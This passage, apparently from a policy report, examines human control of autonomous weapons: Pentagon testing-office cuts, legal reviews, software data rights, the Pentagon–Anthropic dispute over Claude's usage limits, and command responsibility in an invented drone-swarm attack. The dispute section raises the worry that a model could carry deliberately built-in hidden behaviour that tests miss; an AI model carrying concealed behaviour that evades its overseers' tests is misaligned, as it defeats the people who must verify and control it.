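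The 2023 directive requires testers to check updates for new "operating states" and for damage to safety features, using automated tools where feasible. A munition might have separate states for searching, following a vehicle, attacking and turning away, and a table of which states can lead to which others. If an update lets the munition go straight from losing its link to attacking, the table has changed, and the directive allows for a new operational test of the whole weapon. This rule is sensible because a new path between familiar states could remove the operator's last chance to intervene.

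Repeating 3,000 trials every month would be impractical, so testers are likely to keep a library of recorded scenes and run each new version through it. The company could then tune its software to the library and improve its score without improving the weapon. To prevent this, the manual requires a separate set of test data that the developers never see and that includes unfamiliar conditions. The set should grow over time. This protects tests of the recognition software, but somebody still has to check whether operators understand the new version. If an update makes the software more accurate but changes the kind of mistake it makes, operators will still be looking for the old mistakes.

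The manual also concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, is one way to train drones to manoeuvre or work as a group. The 2023 directive still requires rigorous tests of weapons trained this way, but testers can't rely on this manual for the procedures.

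### The cuts to the testing office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee operational tests independently of the services. The office approves test plans for major programmes and others on its oversight list. For autonomous weapons, the 2023 directive also gives it a say in what data to collect after fielding and what retesting an update needs.

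In the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (27 May 2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian posts, 15 military staff and at most one senior executive, and to end contractor support within seven days. He gave efficiency as the reason, citing an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hampered the rapid deployment of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year and told the acting director to keep meeting the office's legal duties.

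Two audits help to test this reasoning. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, examined the cuts themselves. It found that they had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that the office had 126 civilian posts before the order, of which 106 were filled. The audit's own breakdown covers fewer posts, probably because it omits units that the reorganisation abolished:

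| Civilian posts in the testing office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total listed** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The office therefore regained some staff, but mostly for space and cyber. Land warfare, the area most likely to cover an army's loitering munition, had about a quarter of its former posts. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that one of the abolished units had handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

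The number of weapons programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. The cuts do not explain every removal. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee others. Even with the shorter list, there were 3.8 programmes for each civilian post in January 2026, up from 2.1 before the order. This ratio is crude because the posts include administrators and exclude military staff.

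The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Breaking Defense reported that these gaps in expertise included electronic warfare. An assessor who knows little about jamming may accept a test in which the operator's link never fails. The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

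The loss of senior posts is less visible but may last longer. The office's deputy directors had been senior executives, who ranked roughly with two-star generals in dealings with the services, according to Defense News. The office gave their duties to lower-ranking action officers, on top of their existing jobs. Its director told the auditors that he was working to create senior supervisory posts instead. An action officer can point out that a test used one munition per operator when the army plans to use six, but may find it harder to persuade a general to delay the weapon and repeat the test.

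Action officers also worried that services might use the middle tier, a faster acquisition pathway, to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. In February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand oversight of them. The 2023 directive requires realistic tests on every pathway, whether or not the office oversees the programme. But for most middle-tier weapons, the only testers who check compliance may belong to the service that wants the weapon.

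GAO identified a greater risk of fielding weapons with undocumented faults. It did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault because of the cuts, though such a case would be hard to recognise if nobody had documented the fault. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee middle-tier programmes.

Congress has already tried to protect the office through Section 904 of the 2026 defence act, which requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to perform its duties. In a letter of 12 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, argued that the Pentagon was not meeting that requirement and had produced no analysis to justify the cuts (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They also objected that the office's annual reports had disappeared from its public website.

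A Pentagon official defended the removal of public weapons testing reports, saying that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine them into detailed profiles of US weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is plausible, since the reports describe faults in many weapons. But the reports were unclassified, and some had been public for years, so adversaries could already have copied those. The removal makes it harder for journalists, researchers and allied buyers to learn whether a weapon's operators could use it properly.

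A 2026 Senate bill would make the commander of a proposed robotics command the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The commander would have ready access to operators and machines, but would be judging weapons that the command itself was trying to field.

### Should testers arrive earlier?

The December 2025 audit gives some independent support to Hegseth's complaint that testing is too slow. It found that traditional tests come late and do little to help programmes develop weapons faster. It also compared testing to a canary in a coal mine, because tests often reveal that a programme rested on optimistic assumptions. Officials then blame the tests for the delay. Employing fewer testers would not correct those assumptions.

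GAO made 13 recommendations that would require the Pentagon and the services to consult testers when they plan a purchase, test in repeated cycles, use detailed digital copies of weapons, and get continuing feedback from users. The Pentagon's policies for urgent purchases and software already included some of these practices. Its policies for major programmes and the middle tier largely did not, although those pathways account for most of its weapons spending.

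The Pentagon agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The rejected recommendation was that the Navy require test plans to include agreements on how testers would obtain users' feedback. The Navy planned instead to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to their test-planning teams, which a manager in a hurry could ignore. The rejected recommendation may be the most important of the 13 for human control, because sailors who will supervise a weapon can point out an unrealistic test before it takes place.

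All 13 recommendations were still open in March 2026. The Pentagon and the Air Force expected to revise their test policies by the end of the year, and the Army by the end of 2027. New rules for the acquisition pathways were due by January 2028. Hegseth had ordered the department to reduce test oversight as part of his November 2025 overhaul of weapons buying. Involving testers earlier could save time overall, but they would have to work on more programmes at once, and the central office now has fewer testers.

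### What a legal review can reveal

A weapon can pass its tests and still need a lawyer's approval. The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of new weapons anyway. The 2023 directive requires each service to have lawyers review any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it intends to acquire or modify. The lawyers must consider domestic and international law, especially the law of war. For a weapon in the senior review, they coordinate both the preliminary and final legal reviews with the Pentagon's general counsel.

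A reviewer normally asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can direct it at military targets. No general treaty explicitly requires human control, but Article 57 of the protocol requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A lawyer therefore has good reason to ask what an operator could see, and when, even if the weapon is accurate.

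The test results that a lawyer sees before fielding usually come from the programme. Suppose the army's file on the loitering munition lists 190 hits on 200 targets and 40 of 40 stop commands obeyed. If the testers told the operators when to press the button, the second figure shows that the button and radio worked, but not whether an operator could recognise a bus and decide to stop.

The lawyer would have to ask for facts that the summary left out:

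- whether the operators knew that a fault was coming;
- how many munitions each operator supervised, and how many a unit will assign in combat;
- how many different operators took part, and how much training they had;
- whether the tests included jamming, civilian vehicles and bad weather;
- which software version the testers used, and whether soldiers will receive the same one.

If nobody collected these facts, the lawyer can refuse to approve the weapon, approve it with conditions, or accept the risk. A condition such as "only in open country, with no more than two munitions per operator" could protect human control well if it reaches the commander. But a lawyer who does not know that the test used one munition per operator has no reason to set that condition. Few lawyers have the staff or equipment to run their own trials, so they depend on the programme office for answers and for knowing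 which questions to ask.

Faster approval makes this worse. Lawyers now generally have ten days to review a counter-drone weapon, which may be enough time to read a good test report but not to organise a missing test. Updates are also difficult to review because the directive requires legal review of modifications but does not specify how large a software change must be to count as one. The programme office will usually know about the change first, and lawyers can review it only if someone tells them about it.

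The lawyers' position is probably weaker in many other countries. Only a small minority of the more than 170 parties to Additional Protocol I are publicly known to have a regular procedure for reviewing weapons. Others may review weapons case by case, or in secret, since Article 36 does not oblige states to publish anything. When a country imports an autonomous weapon, the exporter's review may have assumed different operators, terrain and rules of engagement, and the importer may be unable to obtain the original test data.

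In February 2025 US Defense Secretary Hegseth moved to replace the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. This did not change the legal standard for new weapons, but it could make reviewers more reluctant to delay a favoured programme over missing evidence, especially when the objection is that a test used too few operators rather than that the weapon is plainly illegal.

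The following month, news organisations reported that the Pentagon planned to close its main office for reducing civilian harm, along with the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had required by law. Staff who investigate harm to civilians can learn how operators and weapons behave outside a test range. If they found that crews had repeatedly mistaken buses for military vehicles at dusk, testers could include dusk conditions in the next trial, and lawyers could restrict the weapon's use until they had the result. Without such staff, reviewers would depend even more on evidence from the programme staff who want their approval.

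## Who has control when a company owns the software?

Programme staff can pass on only the evidence they have, and much of the evidence may belong to the company that wrote the weapon's software. Suppose the army's 5,000 loitering munitions keep mistaking snow-covered buses for armoured vehicles, and a company owns the recognition software. The contract determines whether the army may investigate and repair the fault itself or can only report it to the company.

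### What the army needs to repair its own weapon

Data rights are the government's permission to use, copy, change and share a contractor's software and technical information. Under the Pentagon's long-established contract rules, these rights depend mainly on who paid for development. If the government paid for everything, it may do almost anything with the software. If both sides paid, the government may share the software with a rival company for government work, but has to wait, usually five years, before allowing commercial use. If only the company paid, the government may run the software but can share it with outsiders only in narrow circumstances. Commercial software normally comes with the company's standard licence.

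Buying quickly favours products that companies developed with their own money, so it tends to leave the government with narrow rights to the software. A right to change the source code is also little use if the contract doesn't require the company to hand it over, and the army may not notice that omission until it needs the code.

Source code reveals little about a neural network anyway, because the network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that training produced. To deal with the snow fault, the army would need more than code:

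| What the army wants to do | What it needs | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Find out why the software confuses buses | The training pictures, their labels and a record of how the company trained the software | The army sees the mistakes but has to guess at the cause |
| Test the software independently | A copy it can run thousands of times and may give to outside testers | The army relies on the company's own tests |
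| Correct the fault | The weights, the training tools and the digital key that the munition checks before it accepts new software | The army waits for the company and pays its price |
| Switch the munition off | Control of the command link, with no step that passes through the company's computers | A fault or dispute at the company could block the command |

Companies have good reasons to resist some of these demands. The training pictures may be a company's most valuable asset, or it may have licensed them from someone else. An army that received everything could also give the work to a cheaper rival. But the army can often manage without ownership. For example, a third party could hold the training pictures and release them only if the company went bankrupt or refused to fix a fault.

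The contract should also settle who owns the recordings that munitions make in combat. The company needs them to improve its software, and the army needs them to investigate attacks. If only the company can decode the recordings, anyone investigating a strike on a bus depends on the firm whose software selected the bus as a target.

The effects of a poor contract can last for decades. In 2023, more than 20 years after development of the F-35 fighter began, GAO reported that the Pentagon still relied heavily on contractors to maintain the aircraft and lacked technical data it needed to do more of the work itself. A second supplier would give the army an alternative, but switching would be slow. Replacement software makes different mistakes, so testers and operators would have to start again. The new software would also have to work with the first company's airframe, and that kind of integration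 failed on the Navy's drone boats.

### Updates from a distance

Many companies can update their products' software over a network. A company with such a connection might correct the snow fault in every munition within two days of a report. It could also send a faulty update to all 5,000 at once, or disable them during a payment dispute. An enemy who stole the company's credentials could do the same.

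The army could keep most of the benefit by requiring two digital signatures on each update. The company's signature would show that nobody had tampered with the software, and the army would sign after testing it. A few munitions could receive the update first, and each could keep the previous version in case crews needed it.

Another approach is to cut the company's connection entirely. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this arrangement for Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's Claude language model for national security users. Once the Pentagon or its contractor had installed a model, it did not change, and Anthropic could not access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users typed. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested a new version before it completely replaced the old one. This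 prevented Anthropic from secretly changing a model in use, but also from noticing a dangerous use or repairing a fault remotely.

### What "autonomous" means in a brochure

Even after negotiating a contract, a buyer may misunderstand the product. The phrase "autonomous engagement with human oversight" could describe a semi-autonomous munition or an operator-supervised autonomous one. A company can emphasize the same munition's autonomy to a general worried about jamming and its human oversight to a minister worried about accidents.

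The contract should specify whether the munition attacks if the operator does nothing and whether it attacks if the link fails, with a test for each. Settling these two points removes much of the doubt.

Promises of restraint can be just as unclear. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of "fully autonomous weapons". Neither phrase is a weapon class in the 2023 directive, and it is uncertain whether either covers a weapon that chooses its own targets under an operator's supervision. Software that recommends targets to a person would probably fall outside both.

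### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave commercial customers, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations, but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

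In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. The Arms Control Association took the order to imply that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that, given what the company had learned from training and testing Claude, it did not consider the model safe for either of the uses they barred.

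Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

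The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. The Pentagon then gave its own organisations 180 days to remove the company's products, which suggests that some had become quite dependent on them.

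Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, explains that the Pentagon relied on two laws. One, known as Section 3252, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March:

| Date in 2026 | Section 3252 (federal court in California) | 2018 act (D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington) |
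|---|---|---|
| 26 March | The judge temporarily blocks the government's actions | |
| 8 April | | The court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Early June | | The Pentagon reaffirms the designation |
| 27 August | The judge rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 25 September | | The court upholds the designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

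The California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. It also found that the company did not meet Section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about the 2018 act. The majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling and that Congress's words point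 to different threats.

The cases concern different laws, so the September ruling did not overturn the August one, but it left Claude excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain. The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

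### Hidden limits and ordinary faults

The Pentagon changed its account of the danger during the litigation. In a memo of 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic could try to disable or alter Claude during military operations. The government later retreated from the claim that the company had access to deployed models. In a court filing quoted by Law & Crime, Anthropic said the Pentagon now feared that the company would build in limits before delivery and that tests might miss them.

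The appeals judges also asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" it delivered them or their updates, as the law firm Jones Walker noted. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that the model was still unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

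This second concern is harder to dismiss because, although the Pentagon can remove a company's access to a deployed model, no practical test can rule out every hidden behaviour. However, the concern applies to every supplier of such models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The concern also supports part of Anthropic's case, because Pentagon tests that might miss a limit engineers built in on purpose might also miss a fault nobody intended. Unreliability was one of Anthropic's reasons for refusing to allow autonomous warfare.

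The dispute shows more about contracts than about weapons already in use. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon is not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model in autonomous weapons. The Service also cites reports that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, but that does not mean the model selected targets.

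### Should a supplier be able to refuse a use?

Voters can remove a president, and a president can remove a general, but neither can remove a software company's chief executive. AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a company can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". A supplier also rarely has the intelligence a commander acts on. If several suppliers each set their own conditions, a commander might discover during a battle that the conditions on two parts of one system conflict.

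Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits. That would be unworkable for a ship's missile defences. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms, and Amodei publicly accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

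A supplier may know about failures that a buyer has never seen, because it has tested the model in many more settings. It can refuse to sell the software for untested uses without claiming command of the forces that would use it, just as a parachute maker can refuse to sell parachutes for untested loads. The phrase "any lawful use" does not solve this problem, because an attack can be lawful in principle while the software is too unreliable to carry it out. The phrase also does not specify who decides what is lawful. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, asks whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits. He favours Congress, at least for domestic surveillance.

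A company's refusal before a sale does little harm to command authority, because the military can buy elsewhere or build its own software. Withdrawing a product that soldiers already depend on is much harder to defend. The company's reasons also matter. Anthropic argued both that Claude was unreliable and that removing the limits would contradict the company's values. A weapons buyer should give far more weight to the first argument, because the buyer can test reliability and a better model might fix the problem.

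Even a well-founded refusal gives civilians limited protection. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in its contracts, so it could neither enforce them technically nor see whether the Pentagon obeyed them. Hegseth told the company that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. If one of them accepts the work, the Pentagon may proceed with the weapon using a model that is no more reliable.

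A refusal may be more useful as a warning, since it shows testers and legislators where to look. Suppliers will give fewer warnings if they expect to lose business for doing so. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, argues that the September ruling increased uncertainty for contractors. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, an executive order of 20 November also requires federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their government work, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. This could make it harder for Congress to learn from a company that its software was unfit for a weapon.

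### Who may change a fielded system?

The White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system on which forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps protect human control, since a commander would lose control of munitions that stopped working after a decision at the company's headquarters or began choosing targets differently after an unannounced update.

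Preventing the company from changing a weapon does not enable the military to change it. The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", including the ability to take corrective action, but does not require agencies to obtain weights, training data or signing keys. If the army cut the company's connection without having bought these, it could stop using the munition but could not repair its software.

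Approval can also delay an urgent fix. Suppose the latest software wrongly selects a bus once in every 500 attacks, and the army makes 250 attacks a day. While the army waited for approval, the software would make one such mistake every two days on average, and an operator might not catch it. Installing an untested correction could make things worse, so the army would do better to return to the previous version or stop using the munition in snow. An officer could order either within hours of hearing about the fault, but only if the contract obliged the company to report faults at once and named an officer with the power to act. The memorandum requires neither, and sets no deadline for approving a fix.

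Its wording also leaves unclear whether "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" applies to all the forbidden abilities or only to modifying the system. If it applies only to modifying, a company could not keep an off switch even if the army wanted one, for example to disable munitions that an enemy had captured. Nguyen reads the condition as covering disabling and degrading too, which would allow an approved off switch.

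The clause would have taken little power from Anthropic, which could not switch off its models once they were deployed. It could matter more for a company that runs targeting software on its own computers and can see that a customer is using it unlawfully. A company is a poor judge of what is lawful in war, which is an argument for removing its power to switch the software off. However, the military would then depend more on testers, lawyers and Congress to discover misuse, and the Pentagon has cut its testing office.

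NSPM-11 also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the termination requirement as a measure against companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. But the memorandum's policies also call for reliable and robust systems, so an agency could use the same requirement against a company that kept delivering faulty software.

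A supplier deciding whether to object to a planned use has to guess which conduct officials will punish. Contracts could reduce that doubt by stating that officials will not hold it against a company if it reports a fault or declines to certify a weapon for conditions it has not tested.

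## Who in the chain of command decides, and who answers for the result?

A contract can specify who may change a weapon's software, but officers decide when to use the weapon and against which targets. In the United States, those officers usually work for a different organisation from the one that bought the weapon and trained its crew.

The military services recruit, train and equip forces, and the combatant commands direct them in operations. Congress reinforced this division in 1986 with the Goldwater-Nichols Act. Orders for operations run from the president through the defence secretary to the combatant commander. The army's chief answers for whether a munition works and whether soldiers know how to use it, but is outside this chain and so cannot order an attack with it.

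### What the services know and the commands need to know

The 2023 directive follows the same division. The services must design weapons that allow appropriate levels of human judgment, test them, write the tactics for using them, and certify that operators have been trained. Combatant commanders must use the weapons with appropriate care, fit them into mission plans, and stay within the limits set by design, testing, training and approval.

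Commanders can respect a weapon's limits only if someone has told them what those limits are. The directive requires the services to provide training and doctrine that enable commanders to understand these limits. But it requires certification only for operators, and it does not require a service to give the commander the test report or a list of the conditions in which the test results hold.

Suppose that operators in tests recognised a bus at 750 metres in daylight but only at 400 metres at dusk. The operators' course reduces this to "take extra care in poor light". The planning staff at a combatant command did not attend the course, and their data sheet describes the munition as usable by day and night. Every document is accurate, but a commander who reads only the data sheet may schedule an attack for dusk, when operators will recognise a bus too late to stop the munition.

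The service has the duty to watch for changes that call for new tests, but crews in combat will often notice a new fault first, so what they learn also has to reach the service. The directive does not expressly require the combatant command to send the service its evidence, although the Pentagon's testing office can order data collection after fielding.

A short statement of operating limits, like the one in an aircraft's flight manual, would help. It could list the light, terrain, software version and number of munitions per operator for which the test results are valid. A named officer in the combatant command would then have to approve and report any departure from those limits.

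### One attack, from intent to engagement

Armed forces call the process of choosing and attacking targets "targeting". The researcher Merel Ekelhof thinks the debate about autonomous weapons has paid it too little attention. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) argues that any analysis of human control should begin with targeting, because that is where people exercise control.

Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff have planned for, while dynamic targeting covers those that appear during operations. The dynamic cycle has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means determining the target's exact location, and "target" means choosing a weapon and obtaining approval.

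The following attack is invented. A US brigade has a swarm of 12 loitering munitions, which the Pentagon has classified as semi-autonomous.

| Stage | Decision | What the decision relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's intent | A division commander orders the brigade to keep enemy tanks away from a bridge until dawn | The division's view of the battle |
| Rules of engagement | Forces may attack enemy armoured vehicles, but need higher approval near hospitals and clinics | Orders from higher headquarters |
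| Target nomination | An intelligence officer proposes a formation of ten tanks in a wood | Pictures from a reconnaissance aircraft |
| Legal advice | A military lawyer advises that the tanks are a lawful target, and notes a village seven kilometres away | The same pictures and the weapon's legal review |
| Delegation | The division commander has let brigades approve strikes that are unlikely to harm civilians, so the brigade commander approves this one | The staff's estimate and the lawyer's advice |
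| Activation | An operator enters the target, the area and a time limit, and launches the swarm | The brigade commander's order |
| Engagement | The munitions fly to the wood, find the tanks and attack | The operator's settings and the recognition software |

The lawyer advises the commander, who makes the decision and may overrule the advice but then has to answer for doing so. By the time the operator launches the swarm, at least five people have made or shaped the decision, but none of them will choose which munition hits which tank.

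### Does spreading control strengthen it?

Ordinary air strikes also spread control over many people. Ekelhof worked through an example in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), in which a crewed F-16 attacks a military compound with satellite-guided bombs. Such bombs steer to coordinates, so a pilot can release them through cloud without seeing the compound. Other people have normally identified the buildings, estimated the harm to neighbours and chosen the bombs. People made all the important decisions, but someone who looked only in the cockpit would find little human control.

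Ekelhof's doctoral thesis, *The Distributed Conduct of War* (2019), is named after this division of labour. In another article, Ekelhof complains that nobody knows what "meaningful human control" means in practice, and denies that it is the only or best way to describe the human role.

Dividing control among several people can make it stronger. A lawyer at headquarters has more time to think than an operator under fire, and an intelligence officer may know that the enemy has parked decoys in the wood. If several people have to agree, an attack is less likely to result from one person's anger or fatigue.

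But the brigade's intelligence officer, lawyer and commander all relied on pictures from one aircraft. If those pictures were misleading, three approvals gave no more protection than one. People may also check less carefully when they know somebody else will check later. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that spreading agency between people and machines raises fundamental legal and ethical challenges, which militaries should not treat as straightforward problems.

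The swarm differs from the air strike because its software may select a tank after the last person has acted, whereas people selected the compound, which cannot move. A commander can check whether anyone still has control at that point by picking an event that should stop the attack, such as a crew climbing out of its tank to surrender, and asking who would see it and whether that person could recall the munition. If nobody could, requiring more signatures before launch would not give anyone that control.

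*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, proposes dividing oversight among designers, who would write the basic logic; operational commanders, who would set the mission's limits; and field supervisors, who would stay in contact with the system and override it when necessary. This would assign somebody to watch for the surrendering crew, but it would work less well under jamming because the supervisors would lose contact.

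Completing every stage does not prove that anyone exercised judgment, either. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare (2026)*, a chapter published by a Pentagon studies centre in Hawaii, distinguishes following procedure from judging well and warns that reducing ethics in war to technical compliance is dangerous. The brigade could fill in every form correctly and still launch the swarm at a wood the tanks had already left.

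### When the formation scatters

Just Security describes a case in which a tank formation scatters during the 20 minutes before a swarm arrives, and the swarm then hunts for single tanks.

Suppose the tanks left as soon as the aircraft had photographed them, and drove at 30 kilometres an hour. After 20 minutes they could be up to ten kilometres away, somewhere in an area of:

π × (10 km)² ≈ 314 km²

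After ten minutes the area would have been about 79 square kilometres, a quarter of the size. The village, seven kilometres from the wood, is outside that smaller area but inside the larger one. The lawyer had good reason to disregard the village for an attack on the wood, but not for a search of everywhere the tanks might have gone.

Under US policy, the search may have turned the swarm from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. A swarm that attacks any tank of the right model selects its own targets, because a model of tank is not a specific target group. If the Pentagon had approved the swarm only for semi-autonomous use, the combatant commander would have failed in the duty to prevent autonomous use without senior approval. The case for calling the swarm semi-autonomous would be stronger if sensors had tracked the ten tanks continuously from the wood, because it would then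 be pursuing vehicles that a person had chosen.

Under the law of war, attacking an enemy tank from another unit would usually be lawful, even though nobody had approved that particular tank as a target. It would be unlawful to attack a crew that had clearly surrendered, or to attack when the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military gain. Suppose one munition finds and attacks a tank beside a village clinic, killing 15 patients, and investigators conclude that a person looking at the scene should have called off the attack.

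In everyday military usage, a commander answers for everything a unit does. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* defines responsibility in this way, and holds that a commander can delegate control to a machine while keeping command. As a doctrine of criminal law, command responsibility is much narrower. It makes commanders guilty of failing to deal with their subordinates' crimes. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I contains a version of it, and although the United States is not a party, its Supreme Court accepted the principle in 1946 in the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. A prosecutor normally has to prove four things:

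| What a prosecutor must prove | Facts in this case | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A subordinate committed a war crime, or was about to | The operator launched the swarm as ordered, and the software chose the tank beside the clinic | Software cannot commit a crime, and the operator probably did not intend one |
| The commander had effective control over the subordinate | The brigade commander could give the operator orders and discipline them | Whether control over the operator matters if the operator could not recall the swarm |
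| The commander knew of the crime or had reason to know | The commander knew that tanks can drive away in 20 minutes | Whether this was a warning of a crime or only of a possible accident |
| The commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it | The commander could have set a smaller area or told the swarm to break off | Which steps were reasonable, and whom to punish afterwards |

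The case would probably fail because there is no guilty subordinate. A prosecutor could instead charge the brigade commander with ordering the attack, but would have to prove a guilty state of mind. The statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, though other tribunals have sometimes accepted recklessness in attacks on civilians. A commander who sent the swarm to search 314 square kilometres, knowing that the area contained a village, would be at greater risk of conviction than one who set tight limits that the software failed to follow.

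It is also unclear which moment lawyers should use to judge the commander's decision. They assess an attack by what the commander knew, or should reasonably have found out, at the time. The approval was reasonable when the tanks were in the wood. Nobody decided whether to attack the tank beside the clinic, so there is no later decision to assess. The duty to cancel an attack when its illegality becomes apparent is similarly hard to apply, because no one was watching and it is unclear to whom the illegality could have become apparent.

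Small changes in the facts would make responsibility much clearer. If the operator had seen the formation scatter and told the brigade commander, and the commander had let the swarm continue towards the village, both would have acted with knowledge of the relevant facts. If reports from earlier attacks had shown that the munitions often struck near buildings, the commander would have had a warning. A commander might therefore see a legal advantage in receiving fewer reports, but the phrase "reason to know" is meant partly to stop commanders from protecting themselves by ignoring warnings.

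If a criminal case failed, other people or institutions might still have to answer for the deaths. US military law punishes dereliction of duty, including neglect, so the army could discipline the commander without proving a war crime. The state also remains responsible for violations by its armed forces. The Senate's defence bill would require weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association. That wording would support the principle that a person must answer, but would not settle who that should be in the brigade's attack.

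### Deciding before the event

The brigade commander could have removed much of the doubt by deciding before launch what the swarm should do if the tanks had moved. For example, the order might have allowed attacks only within two kilometres of the wood, only in the first five minutes after arrival, and only against groups of at least six tanks. If any of these conditions wasn't met, the munitions would have had to fly to an empty field and disarm.

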